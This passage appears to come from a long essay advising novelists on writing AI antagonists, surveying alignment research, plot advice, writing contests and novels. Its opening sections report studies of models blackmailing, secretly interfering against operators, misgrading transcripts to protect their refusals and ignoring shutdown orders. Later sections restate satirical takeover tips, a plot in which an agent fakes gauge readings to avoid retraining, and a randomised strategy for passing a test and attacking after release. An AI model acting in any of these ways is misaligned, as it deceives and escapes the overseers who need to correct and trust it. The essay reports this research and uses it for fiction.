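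However, a more convincing scenario might have produced more blackmail. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test, it blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This inference depends on the model's stated beliefs being sincere, and Anthropic wasn't sure that they were.

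A year later, other researchers at the company offered an explanation in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They think Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and hadn't prepared it to act as an agent, so it took the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way it expected an AI character to behave. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name. Training Claude on conversations in which it advised users about their ethical dilemmas reduced its rate of misconduct on three such tests from 22% to almost nothing.

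The original plot has also stopped working on many newer models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios and got mostly refusals, but cautioned that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios. Strong goals still reliably trigger scheming in older models. In *SchemeArena* (2026), giving agents an explicit long-term goal raised their rate of scheming to 74–81%.

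### Newer models and their principles

Aengus Lynch, who had worked on the Kyle experiment, later looked for new failures in newer systems with a different team. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found models working against their operators because they disagreed with them. In one simulation, a team at an AI company planned to alter a model in a way that might leave it unable to say that it withdrew its consent. The team had overruled an objection from the agent running the experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11 of them. Ten of the other models never interfered secretly, though several interfered openly without permission.

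In another test, Lynch and colleagues asked models to grade transcripts in which an AI had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress other AIs. The graders only had to record whether the AI had followed its instructions. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86% of the time when a correct one would have helped train such refusals out of future models. When a correct answer would instead have protected the refusals, its error rate fell to 17%.

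These models weren't trying to save themselves from a five o'clock shutdown, and many viewers would share their objections. A model like this could make a better antagonist than Alex, because the audience might be on its side until it starts lying. However, the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour, and in 12 of its 20 runs Gemini voiced suspicion that it was being tested. They also mention a real case with a much pettier motive. After a volunteer who helps maintain popular charting software rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

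The nearest real equivalent of the shipping agent is in *ShutdownMod* (2026), by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues. They interrupted seven models with stop orders at different points in ordinary programming jobs, 63,000 times in all, and gave the models a way to check that each order was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the second set.

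An agent that cared only about finishing its work would have resisted far more often. Most of these models seem to have something like the second goal that Thorstad describes, and it usually outweighs the goal of finishing the work. A story about an AI that fights every attempt to switch it off would exaggerate what current systems do. A story in which the AI nearly always stops would be more accurate, and a rare case where it doesn't could still cause the disaster.

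Some refusals were sensible. When Biyani and colleagues took away the means of checking, Claude Fable 5, which had obeyed every order on the second set of tasks, ignored 23% of them. But when the researchers hid fake stop orders in files the models had to read, Fable 5 fell for only one of 32, while the more obedient Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for 26. A thief could therefore halt the shipping firm's lorries more easily if the firm used the more obedient agent.

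In the sessions with real developers, however, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had checked the order and found it genuine. In about a quarter of the failures there, the model explained that the task was more important. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was nearly gone, it treated this as a reason to hurry. On another occasion, it confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was real and then asked to postpone it because it had finished the work but hadn't handed it in.

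## How can an author write a character smarter than the author?

Once an AI has a believable reason to fight people, it has to fight well, and the author has to think of its moves. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he wanted to follow his published story "Bookworm, Run!" with a sequel about the first human with artificially raised intelligence. He tried something similar, and the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

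Vinge tells this story in a passage reprinted in *Vinge law*, a short entry about the problem. He concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children, in disguise or, as one television comedy did, senile. He also came to think that the same problem would apply to predicting real history. Once minds greater than ours exist, a writer can no more predict what follows than a dog could have predicted television. Vinge called that point the Technological Singularity.

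Yudkowsky restated the lesson as a law that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue, the chess computer, would move next, you could play chess as well as it does. Even without knowing its moves, you can still predict that it will win.

Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's verdict silly, because his own magazine had described space travel decades before NASA. The comparison works for outcomes but not for plans. A writer could describe a moon landing without designing the rocket's engine, because readers can follow the story without the design. But in a battle of wits, the plan is most of the story, so someone has to come up with it.

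### What authors have that their characters lack

In his guide to intelligent characters, Yudkowsky describes three ways to cheat the law that a character can't be smarter than the author. The author can plant something useful in an early chapter, while the character has to make do with whatever is at hand. The author can choose only problems the character can solve. And the author can decide that an idea that sounds good will work, even though many such ideas fail in real life. Yudkowsky warns that "You cannot get something for nothing," but he thinks these tricks can make a character somewhat more intelligent than the author's work alone would.

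Authors also have more time than their characters. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. One reply in *How to write strategy and schemes beyond my real-life capabilities*, a discussion on a website for writers, says that an author doesn't need a character's tactical genius.

In another discussion on the site, *Writing a Super Intelligent AI*, someone who identifies as a professor involved in AI explains why more time helps the author. The best of a thousand ideas is likely to be better than the best of three. If each idea for the AI's next move has a random quality between 0 and 100, the best of three will average 75 and the best of a thousand will average 99.9. An author who has three ideas in an afternoon might have twenty in a month, and the best of those will average about 95. The author can then write a scene in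 which the AI comes up with that idea in a second.

The calculation assumes that the machine's ideas are of a kind the author could have had. A faster mind is therefore easier to depict than a deeper one, though Niven still found superhuman intelligence very hard to write. Vinge eventually built a limit into the setting of his Zones of Thought novels, where the maximum possible intelligence, including for AIs, is lower closer to the centre of the galaxy.

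Yudkowsky's third trick is the riskiest in a story about AI takeover. If everyone the AI calls does what it asks, a sceptical reader will see the author helping it. Harms is more relaxed about authors settling open questions. Researchers may not know whether some language models really want power or are only playing a role, but a novelist can pick an answer and explore what follows. Readers can accept one assumption like that at the start of a book much more easily than a new one at every step of the AI's plan.

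### Real cleverness and the look of it

Yudkowsky blames Hollywood's portrayals of genius on "absolute laziness", because filmmakers try to depict genius without doing any of the thinking. *On rationalist fiction* (2015), a post on the blog First Church of Space Jesus, summarises the alternative that he and his followers prefer. A writer leaves out the technobabble and bow ties and works out what the character believes and would therefore do. The writer also introduces any tool or rule of the setting before it matters to the plot, and explains the reasoning behind a main character's important decisions. This gives readers a fair chance of solving the problem first, which they don't get when Sherlock Holmes explains everything afterwards.

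The rule about tools applies unchanged to an AI. If the AI is going to unlock every door in a hospital in chapter 20, the reader should know by chapter 3 that it controls the locks.

Being baffled by human feelings is a stock trait of intelligent machines in fiction, much like the bow tie for intelligent people. The professor calls Data, the android in Star Trek who doesn't get jokes, "dumb and unscientific writing". Data thinks much faster than people, so he should have noticed that jokes are a common pattern, and he could have practised laughing until he sounded sincere. In a similar tip that Armstrong liked, a reader of his list told the AI to look up emotions in a psychology textbook, because a plan that ignores them is stupid.

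Another contributor to the writers' discussion defends Data, arguing that a character sounds non-human if you take away something essentially human. That may give a machine a distinctive voice, but it doesn't make it look intelligent. A third contributor suggests a better approach, using the example of an AI that you ask to buy milk while you're both standing outside a supermarket. It crosses the road to a small shop instead, because it has already checked a database and found that the supermarket has run out. If you asked why, it would be as puzzled as you would be if asked why you had used a light switch. The reader sees the machine do something odd and can then work out that it was right.

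Showing the character's reasoning is harder. One contributor tells authors not to predict a superintelligence's thoughts, because readers will notice every fault in the logic. But today's models often write out their reasoning before they act, and their developers can read it. A novelist can include some of that text without requiring the reader to believe it, just as Anthropic wasn't sure that Claude's stated beliefs were sincere.

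First Church of Space Jesus objects that clear thinking takes food, rest and time, so characters who always behave rationally are unrealistic. The story also becomes predictable if nobody acts rashly. A machine doesn't need food or sleep, so the humans should make most of the rash decisions.

The machine can still be wrong about things it has no way of knowing. The professor's examples include the next coin flip, a traffic jam caused by an overturned truck, and whether a man called Roger will fall for a trick. Another contributor thinks a superintelligence should just get what it wants, ideally by telling one person one thing and then waiting. That makes a good twist, but events the machine can't foresee, like the overturned truck, are more useful to a novelist for filling the chapters before it.

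A clever opponent should also have good arguments for its side. In *How to Write Deep Characters*, Yudkowsky quotes the novelist Orson Scott Card's view that propaganda works only if readers feel the author has been fair to the other side. Yudkowsky suggests writing about a moral dilemma that the author hasn't yet resolved. A writer could apply this to a machine by giving it an argument against being shut down that the engineers can't answer.

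### The films behind Armstrong's list

Armstrong's list for evil AIs is mostly about failing to think this way. He doesn't name any films, but in every tip except those about humanoid robots, he seems to be mocking a habit familiar from films.

| Armstrong's tip for the AI | The film habit it seems to mock |
|---|---|
| 2. Be at least as good at killing people as people are | Robot armies that lose gunfights |
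| 3. Don't think in stories; everyone should be dead before the opening credits end | An attack that leaves time for a last-minute rescue |
| 4. Don't keep resentful people with technical skills around | The underground resistance with a gifted hacker |
| 5. Be creative, for example by removing the oxygen | Machines that hunt people one at a time |
| 6. Prepare everything first, and be useful in the meantime | The computer that declares war as soon as it wakes up |
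| 7. Take less than an hour, and preferably half a second | A war that lasts for years |
| 8. Stop if you start acting like a human | The machine that makes speeches or wants company |
| 9. Spread out until you are harder to destroy than the internet | The central computer that one hero can blow up |

A reader complained that the fourth and sixth tips contradict each other, because an AI can't make itself indispensable to people it has already got rid of. Armstrong answered that the sixth applies before the attack and the fourth after it. Other readers added that the AI shouldn't explode when asked "Why?" and should answer a paradox with "I don't care."

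One reader, James Miller, proposed two tips that would have given the AI reasons to spare humanity. In one, he warned it that it might someday meet an alien superintelligence, which would distrust a machine that had destroyed its makers. Keeping people alive takes resources, so it would be a believable sign of good character. Yudkowsky rejected this as "pure obvious anthropomorphic wishful thinking". Miller was assuming that aliens would judge a stranger as a person might, by how it had treated the weak. Another reader took the idea more seriously and imagined the alien first asking how the AI's originating species was doing.

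An author can still have an AI spare people, but the AI needs a reason that follows from its own goals and knowledge. If the aliens in the novel have already sent a message about how they treat such machines, Miller's argument is no longer wishful thinking.

His other tip was that the AI might be living in a simulation whose human operators would destroy it if it attacked. Yudkowsky regarded this as blackmail and expected a clever AI to ignore it, since nobody has a motive to threaten someone who never gives in. A reader replied that the simulation could be a test rather than a threat. Another worked out that an AI unable to tell the test from the real world could choose at random, behaving well half the time. It would then have a 50% chance of passing the test and a 50% chance of attacking once released, and so a 25% chance of getting what it wants. No other ratio does better. Behaving well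 80% of the time, for example, would give it only a 16% chance. A thriller could have an engineer do this calculation the night before the release.

### Checking a plot for better moves

To check a draft, an author can write down what the AI knows, wants and can do at each turn of the plot, then ask whether a reader could think of a better move for it.

In an imagined thriller, an AI agent runs a city's reservoir. In training, it learned to keep the water gauges in the green rather than to keep the water itself low. An engineer called Ines notices that one gauge doesn't match the actual water level. She schedules the agent for retraining on Friday, and in the first draft of the story, it responds by going to war.

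| The agent's move | Knows | Can do | Wants | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: threatens Ines over the loudspeaker | She distrusts one gauge | Recalibrate gauges and write reports | Green gauges after Friday too | Fix the gauge and report the fault itself |
| Wednesday: locks her out of the control room | A storm is coming | Advise the managers | A delay | Point out that changing software in a storm is dangerous |
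| Thursday: floods the access road | Floods bring inspectors | Open and close the sluice gates | No attention | Keep the water low |

Giving the agent a better move on Thursday changes the whole book. A clever agent that wanted the gauges to stay green would manage the reservoir properly for as long as it could, because nobody inspects a reservoir that works. The author now needs a moment when it can't, so in the second draft the storm brings in more water than the gates can release. A red gauge would get the agent retrained sooner, so it fakes a green reading while the people downstream are asleep.

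The author then has to run the check again. A reader may ask why the agent thinks nobody will look at the river. The agent has a reason, because it is two in the morning and the cameras show an empty bank. But a retired teacher checks the water level every night against marks on a bridge and writes it in a notebook. However intelligent the agent is, it can't know about a notebook that no camera has seen. The teacher has to appear in the first chapter, though, or readers will think the author invented him to save the town.

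If the people who check a plot find no better moves for the AI, this shows only that the AI isn't more stupid than they are. The author can raise the standard by asking ten friends to each spend a weekend looking for better moves, and then having the AI character use the best ones. This is worth doing before publication because readers will look for better moves too, and readers of the novel *Virtua* found a hole in its plot.

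### When the humans have no chance

An AI that passes every check may leave the humans with nothing to do. One of Armstrong's readers thought that his tips about preparing in secret and striking quickly ruled out a Hollywood film, and skluug gave much the same explanation for why Skynet is such a poor general. Campbell may have had this problem in mind too, since zhurnaly's *YouCannotWriteThatStory* suggests he knew how much trouble a story gets into when one character is far more capable than the others.

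*Enemies make mistakes*, by someone who has run role-playing games for more than 30 years, describes a fight in which the author played a monster as cleverly as possible. Two rounds in, the monster was on course to kill a player's character or two and escape, leaving the other players feeling helpless, so the author switched to tactics that only looked clever. Players enjoy enemies who seem to be a step ahead, but an enemy that really out-thinks them makes them feel foolish. Readers of a novel aren't in the fight, so they can probably tolerate more of this, but they would still get bored if nothing the characters did could make a difference.

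An author can avoid the problem by setting the story while the AI is still limited, as Vinge suggested with superhuman children. At that stage the reservoir agent can lose to a man with a notebook, so either side could win. But a defeated machine reassures the audience, and the advisers mostly worry about machines that people can't defeat. The author could undercut the happy ending by having the city order a more capable version.

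In a story told from inside a laboratory or an office, the main conflict can be between people, such as an engineer who wants to stop the project and another who has promised a launch date. The AI can be as much smarter than them as the author likes, because the suspense comes from whether they will act in time. It can also stay largely offstage. A contributor to the writers' discussion recommends Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* as a model, because the reader knows its incomprehensible AI only by what it does. The approach probably suits a novel better than a film, since almost every scene would involve software work, which Noessel warns is hard to film.

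The humans can also lose, as horror audiences are used to seeing. A commenter under Vaniver's link to Yudkowsky's guide says the horror film *Oculus* follows many of the guide's rules. The heroine confronts a haunted mirror with cameras, alarms and a timed device for smashing it, and the mirror beats her anyway. Each sensible precaution that fails makes the mirror look cleverer, and the writers never have to explain what it was thinking. A writer could make an AI seem clever in the same way, as long as the precautions are sensible.

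Armstrong's perfect attack is over before the opening credits end, which leaves no time for any of this. But in his sixth tip, the AI is helpful until its preparations are complete, which could take years. A film could be set entirely in that period, with the audience knowing more than the characters.

The reader who ruled out the Hollywood film preferred a society of superintelligences with conflicting goals that have agreed to common rules but sometimes cheat. Armstrong replied that his colleagues in Oxford disagreed about whether living in such a society would make bad AIs behave well or good ones behave badly, and that their answers matched their opinions of free markets. This setup restores the contest, but the humans become spectators and the author has to write several geniuses instead of one.

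For a story set in the present, a limited AI is the best choice, because it is also the most accurate one.

### Starting from the machines of 2026

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Thirty years later, the computer scientist Donald Knuth, quoted in Willison (2023), complained that novelists had spent decades writing about what might happen after the singularity. As far as he knew, none of them had realised that millions of people would first be using machines that were perhaps 0.01% intelligent, at almost no cost.

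Writers can now see that stage for themselves, and machines have become much more capable since Knuth's remark. A story set now can start with an agent that does long jobs by itself. For example, the agent might take on programming jobs that would each take a skilled person 27 hours, but complete only half of them.

A writer can use these figures to decide how dangerous the agent is and how often it fails. An agent that can do more than three days of a programmer's work on its own is a serious opponent. But if its plan has five steps of that length and it gets only one try at each, it will complete all five about 3% of the time. This gives the humans a chance without the writer having to make the agent stupid, and it gives the agent a reason to leave time for second attempts.

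The setting can be just as specific. Since OpenAI's models got out of their test environment in July, a novelist no longer has to invent the idea of an escape. An imagined company could stop training after a similar incident and restart it without a live internet connection. It could install a central switch that takes half a minute to cut off a model's output, and ask its strongest models to look for holes in the containment. The novelist could set a chapter in that half-minute, or choose one of the models testing the containment as the villain.

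Very little fiction uses material like this. Harms could find almost no stories grounded in existing technology, and he thinks that even people who use chatbots all the time rarely know how they work. He fears that the next big AI story will instead be about "hippy robots" who save humanity and wander off into the woods. Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* is a partial exception. It describes a sudden takeover that relies only on kinds of neural network and effects of scale that researchers already knew about. But it is based on the machine learning of 2022, and a writer today would have to start from very different systems.

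Real AI will also overtake the AI in any novel started now. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that the length of task they can handle doubles in a matter of months. If it doubled every four months, and agents could handle 27-hour tasks when an author began a book, they could handle tasks of more than five working weeks by the time it came out a year later. The author can at least print the month and year on the first page, so that readers can judge the book's AI by that date.

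## What have contests and workshops asked writers for, and what did they get?

Unlike most people who publish rules for AI plots, those who run contests and workshops learn whether writers used their rules, because the writers send them stories. At least five groups have run contests or workshops since 2021, and they asked for quite different things.

### Fables without a sermon

The list in *AI Fables* contains ideas rather than conclusions, partly because Bard was unsure how likely AI was to cause human extinction, but much more confident that readers could learn something from the ideas behind the worry.

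Some of the ten entries on the list would give a novelist a plot. Bard suggests that AI systems might deserve rights, but that giving rights to a system that doesn't deserve them could make it harder to control. A sympathetic character could do harm by guessing wrong either way. Another entry is that several rival AIs would cause different problems from a single dominant one.

Damon Sasi, a fiction writer who had discussed these ideas with Bard, also wanted a story about someone who works on world-ending dangers and leads an ordinary life. Characters who face the end of the world usually spend the whole story fighting it, but Sasi pointed out in the comments that people who work on such dangers mostly lead ordinary lives, among others who find them a bit weird for worrying.

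Sasi then organised a contest. *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest!* keeps Bard's list almost unchanged and adds a heading on psychology. Stories under that heading could show somebody taking the danger seriously without being overwhelmed by dread, or a society changing enough to deal with it. Sasi preferred stories that don't moralise, and gave two examples that have nothing to do with AI, Yudkowsky's *Truer Love's Kiss* and Daniel Abraham's *The Cambist and Lord Iron*. A reader added a good rule for fables, which is to show a situation that makes it obvious what a "utility maximizer" is without using the term.

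The prizes were $1,500, $1,000 and $500. Entrants could send an outline instead of a finished story, spelling mistakes didn't count against them, and the judges ignored anything after the first 6,000 words. Writers who hoped to sell a story elsewhere could submit it privately to protect their first publication rights. Sasi also planned to invite some of the writers to a retreat in Oxford.

The contest ran for about two months and drew between 33 and 40 entries, depending on how you count them. Retreat attendees wrote about 21 more stories and scripts. *The King and the Golem*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, won first prize. It is about how anyone can justify trusting a person, a tool or a belief, and what people lose by trusting nothing. In Alexander Wales's *The Oracle and the Agent*, which came second, people defer to a machine that makes better decisions than they do. Each decision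 is reasonable, but small inconsistencies between them lead to disaster.

The writer dr_s took third place with two stories. One of them, *Mirror, Mirror*, retells a fairy tale, and dr_s had introduced it as mostly about orthogonality and the difficulty of alignment. But the judges praised it for exploring interpretability errors, the mistakes people make when they try to read what is going on inside an AI. When a fable doesn't state its moral, readers may find a different one from the one the author intended.

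The judges didn't describe any of the winning stories as the fable about inner misalignment that Bard had asked for.

### Superintelligence Imagined

The Future of Life Institute had far more money and wanted "creative educational materials". Entrants had to explain the risks, get the science right, and make something easy to distribute widely. The institute suggested, for example, an e-book instead of a printed book, or a version in several languages. It also suggested testing a prototype on the intended audience and revising it in response.

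The Future of Life Institute wanted plausible stories because, according to its brief, a work that presents the risks unrealistically is unlikely to make an audience take them seriously. It also recommended sceptical reading, including Zador and LeCun's essay, Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* and David Krueger's list of rules of thumb that count against the case. It told entrants that their audience might be sceptical, so they might want to address these arguments in their work. A dramatist could go further and give the best of them to an intelligent character.

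The institute received more than 180 entries. It had planned to give five prizes of $10,000, but added a grand prize of $20,000 for *Writing Doom*, a short film about television writers trying to turn a superintelligence into a villain. Seven more works received honourable mentions.

Only one of these 13 works, *Beyond Control*, was listed as a short story. It is an e-book in English and French about four scientists who accidentally create an AI that races towards superintelligence, and it won no money. Two of the $10,000 prizes went to explanatory videos, one built around an interview with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the other using LEGO animation. Another went to a set of magazine covers from the future. The rules may have put some novelists off, because the institute required featured works to be free to its visitors. YouTubers usually post their videos for free anyway, but a novelist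 would have had to give the book away or produce a free sample.

*The Great Plan*, a multimedia piece by Karl von Wendt, fits the advice on superhuman characters better than any other prizewinning story. A president announces the plan to an ecstatic crowd. The people who have to carry it out wonder why it needs so many new data centres, and why nobody is allowed to ask. Von Wendt never reveals the plan, so he doesn't have to invent a scheme worthy of a superintelligence, and one judge liked being left to wonder.

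It's less clear how strictly the judges applied the plausibility test. Most of the nine worked in communications, compliance or ethics rather than technical AI research. One of them excused sensationalism in *Zara Mars*, a graphic novel about a spaceship and its sentient AI, saying readers expect it in a comic book. In their published comments on the 13 works, the judges complain about length much more often than about science. That is partly to be expected, since they had already selected these entries, but a future entrant would still learn more from the comments about brevity than about AI.

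### Stories written for correction

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked for vignettes, which are short, concrete accounts of how the future might go. It didn't care whether they were good as stories. Under the procedure in its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), a participant writes a draft, asks others what is unrealistic about it, revises it, and repeats the last two steps until the objections die down. Researchers wanted to find out whether their abstract ideas about catastrophe or safety still made sense once someone had to say who did what.

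Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo organised an online workshop in June 2021 for people to try this. *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021) says participants don't need literary merit, creativity or even realistic views about the future, and can come just to criticise. Its two examples of useful criticism are "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" and a question about why and how 20 nations in a story would promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI. Either question could expose a serious flaw in a thriller's plot, and a novelist can ask such questions about a draft without knowing computer science.

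Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, contributed the best-known vignette. In *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, he wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way through 2026. He posted those five years first so that criticism could help him write the later ones.

This method makes each year follow from the one before, but it doesn't make the whole history likely. If each year's events had a 70% chance of happening given everything earlier in the story, the full five-year history would have about a 17% chance. Kokotajlo admitted that he had to make a lot up to get that much detail, and he claimed only that he knew of no equally detailed history that was clearly more plausible. A novelist can aim for the same standard.

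### Failure stories at AI Safety Camp

Von Wendt led a similar project in 2023 at AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which newcomers try out safety research in teams. Bard had wanted stories about individual ideas, but von Wendt wanted the complete chain of events from roughly the present day to catastrophe. According to *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* (2023), his team listed possible scenarios, mapped them, and then chose two to write.

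The map in *Paths to failure*, by O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues, is itself useful for plotting. It sorts the possibilities by how independently the AI acts and by whether one system dominates or several compete. The team argues that an AI needn't be superintelligent to get out of control, as long as it is good enough at something like hacking or manipulating people. It needn't act alone either. In what they call "takeover from within", a company could supply the goals and planning while its AI supplies the skills, and the executives could come to rely on the AI until they were only nominally in charge. The team also assumes that an uncontrollable AI would by default have the wrong goals, which many sceptics would dispute.

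*Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)*, the first story by von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues (2023), follows a group of volunteer programmers who build an agent that improves itself. Its goal is to raise its average score on a set of tests. To stop it from running copies of itself, the programmers add a routine that produces an error whenever it tries. The agent treats the error as a bug and gets another AI to help work around it. A reader can follow every step, and the agent isn't rebelling against anyone.

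Kokotajlo doubted the premise because he expected the most capable AI always to come from the big laboratories and thought the open-source models of the time were too weak to start such a process. Von Wendt agreed that the scenario wasn't the most likely one. He said the team had chosen it because few people had described it in detail, and promised that the next one would be more mainstream. Armstrong, who had written the list for evil AIs, asked the team to label the story as fiction from the beginning.

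The second story, *A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)*, shows how a vignette changes under criticism. A company called MegaAI releases a personal assistant that passes every safety test, and users adore it. Within a year the company's directors are taking orders from the assistant, and nobody knows what all its new data centres are for.

Kokotajlo found this more realistic, but he noticed that the assistant seemed to stay the same throughout. He argued that by the time it was designing factories that people didn't understand, it would be doing most of the research on its own successors and would be far smarter than at the start. He suggested adding some paragraphs about this. The team instead added a few lines of dialogue to a scene in which the directors meet in the mountains without their devices. The technology chief insists that the assistant is an ordinary model with some tweaks,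 and the finance chief counters that earlier versions of the assistant developed those tweaks.

Other objections didn't lead to changes. One reader couldn't tell whether the ending was bad without knowing the assistant's real goal. Another didn't see why humanity had to die out. Von Wendt thought a superintelligence would probably turn the Earth into computing machinery, but the team hadn't discussed this thoroughly enough to put it in the story, so they only hinted at it. The readers then argued among themselves about whether safety research would keep pace with AI. Revising until the objections subside, as AI Impacts instructs, can't settle a dispute like that, because any version will annoy somebody. The author has to choose an assumption, and the team listed some of theirs at the end.

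*A Friendly Face* is also about inner misalignment, so Bard got a story on the subject, though not a fable. It has the problem that the reader of the contest announcement had warned about. The safety team explains the danger to a manager in a long speech full of terms such as "mesa optimizer". The manager replies, "So it's like my teenage daughter behaving nicely only while I watch her?" An editor would have cut the speech and kept that question, which makes the same point.

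### Five days of flash fiction

The most recent of these efforts is a fiction contest proposed by Alyssia Jovellanos, an engineer, as her final project for a writing course run by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety. In *Why AI Safety Needs More Science Fiction*, Jovellanos (2025) asked for stories that avoid the usual AI rebellion and deal with subtler failures of alignment. Unlike the Future of Life Institute, she hoped to learn from the results, because she thought writers might come up with new approaches to alignment that researchers could develop into thought experiments.

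That is a lot to ask of a short story, and her own examples show how easily fiction can fail to match the theory. She cites HAL's refusal to open the doors as a failure of inner alignment. But if Mission Control's diagnosis in the early screenplay is right, contradictory orders caused HAL's trouble, so the fault lay in what people had asked HAL to do.

BlueDot turned the proposal into a workshop in January 2025. More than 40 people applied, and Jovellanos reports that participants wrote over a dozen stories in five days. She also wrote a curriculum for it. In *Revision Tips & Checklists for AI Safety Fiction*, she asks writers to revise a draft one layer at a time, checking for faults such as conflicts that resolve too easily and neglected emotional stakes. This is ordinary writing-class advice, and the other organisers gave very little of it. Jovellanos and two other writers, one of them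 the novelist Jenny Williams, have since founded the AI Safety Fiction Collective, which was still looking for its first funding when they introduced it.

### Did the stories get out?

The first person to reply to the contest announcement worried that the stories would stay on the blogs of effective altruists, whose movement tries to do good as efficiently as possible and funds much AI safety work. The commenter feared that either the style would put outsiders off or nobody would make the effort to reach them, a concern that applies to all of these projects. A past winner of two similar contests agreed that even winning stories don't usually circulate much. This writer, who had gone to work for the YouTube channel Rational Animations, recommended starting from something that was already popular.

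Sasi shared the concern and hoped to turn the best entries into books, audiobooks or animations. The winning entry became an animation, Rational Animations' *The King and the Golem* (2024), which came out about a year after the contest and kept almost all of Ngo's text. The channel had 351,000 subscribers the following spring, according to vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), though subscribers don't necessarily watch every video.

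For most of the written stories, the only public measure is points from forum members, which don't show how outsiders responded. *What 2026 looks like* has 596 on LessWrong, while *Agentic Mess* has 46 and *A Friendly Face* has 65. *Writing Doom* has had more than 500,000 views, or about four cents of prize money per view, but the view count doesn't show how many viewers were new to the subject.

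Another commenter had predicted roughly this difference, saying that a few hundred people would watch a video he linked to, but fewer than ten would read a short story. He suggested judging the entries as pitches for the screen. That makes sense for an organiser who mainly wants a large audience, but it is discouraging for prose writers, who need to find readers where people already go for fiction. Jovellanos expected *Flash Fiction Magazine* to publish some of her participants' stories, and Ngo found a publisher. *Book Announcement* introduces his first collection, *The Gentle Romance*, which has 22 stories about AI and humanity.

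## Which novelists took up the advice?

Contest entrants wrote to a set of rules, but most novelists don't, so it is harder to tell whether they used the advice. The best evidence is acknowledgement, where the writer names an adviser or describes what the advice changed. Contact, such as taking a course in AI safety or corresponding with a researcher, is weaker evidence if the writer never says it changed the book. The weakest evidence is resemblance, where a plot follows the rules for unknown reasons.

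A novel's resemblance to the advice is weak evidence of influence, because storytellers were already doing some of what it recommends. HAL turned on its crew in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, decades before anyone posted plot advice about instrumental goals. A novelist whose computer fights for its power supply may have got the idea from that film.

Contact with AI safety writers could have influenced a novel only if it came before the book was finished. The novelist Ken Liu discussed his techno-thriller *All That We See or Seem* on The Existential Hope Podcast in October 2025, in the episode *Ken Liu on What AI Reveals About Humanity*. The book was already on sale, so nothing he heard there could have shaped it.

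### Karl Olsberg's two AI thrillers

The clearest case is Karl von Wendt, who led the failure-story project at AI Safety Camp and made *The Great Plan*. He has published more than 50 books in German under the pen name Karl Olsberg. His first novel came out in 2007 and went straight onto *Der Spiegel*'s bestseller list, according to his author page at the publisher Loewe Verlag.

In Olsberg's *Das System*, the software entrepreneur Mark Helius finds two of his employees dead. Computers all over the world are malfunctioning, and Helius suspects that something murderous is loose on the internet. Either terrorists are behind it or the network has developed a life of its own. The blurb described the book as a disturbingly realistic thriller, but Olsberg has since called it highly speculative. When he announced a later novel, *VIRTUA*, on LessWrong, he admitted that in 2007 he "had no idea how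 an AI could really get out of control".

He knew the technology, having completed a doctorate on AI in 1988 and founded several start-ups in the field. His thesis was about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Someone who builds those may never have to ask what a program would do to protect its goal, so a novelist can't count on a friend who programs to suggest a believable motive for an AI.

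Olsberg took part in AI Safety Camp in 2022, and by January 2023 he had written *Virtua* and translated it into English. In the novel, a psychologist called Daniel joins the Berlin subsidiary of Mental Systems, a company whose AI, Virtua, seems to have put it ahead in the global race to build the first artificial general intelligence. Then a hacker attack appears to destroy years of research, the head of AI safety goes missing, and Daniel tries to find out what happened. One reader particularly liked how the race pushes the project leader to cut back on safety gradually.

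The threat in *Das System* becomes obvious through deaths and worldwide chaos. Virtua acts much less conspicuously, using the name Juna to chat with a man called Jerry and manipulate his emotions. About when Olsberg posted the novel, another LessWrong member described how a language model had "hacked his mind" in a similar way, so within days this part of the plot seemed less speculative.

Olsberg explained the motive behind such a machine in a 2024 interview with Reinhard Heil, who works on technology assessment. Olsberg made the same argument as in the example of the shipping agent and its off switch, and extended it to any attempt to change the AI's goal. He thought such an AI could be dangerous even if it were unable to fry an egg, because it could get people to do things for it, as a dictator does.

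He also compared giving an AI a goal to having a house built. You may fail to explain what you want, the builder may want to do as little as possible for the money, and you may not discover the faults until years later. He argued that all three problems are worse with an AI, partly because you can't take it to court. A novelist could base a plot on any of them. Poor explanation leads to a story about a wish granted too literally, while a fault that stays hidden for years is close to the example of the delivery agent whose learned goal was empty vans.

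The two books also lead readers to expect different outcomes. *Das System* promises a life-and-death hunt, which the humans could win. The English edition of *Virtua* is subtitled "Artificial. Intelligent. Unstoppable." Forum readers found its ending dark, though one had expected the opposite outcome at odds of 60 to 40.

All of this fits the advice, but Olsberg credits the camp only with making him expect artificial general intelligence much sooner. He doesn't say that it gave him Virtua's motive or methods, so the camp is evidence of contact but not of influence on the plot.

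### The gap that readers found

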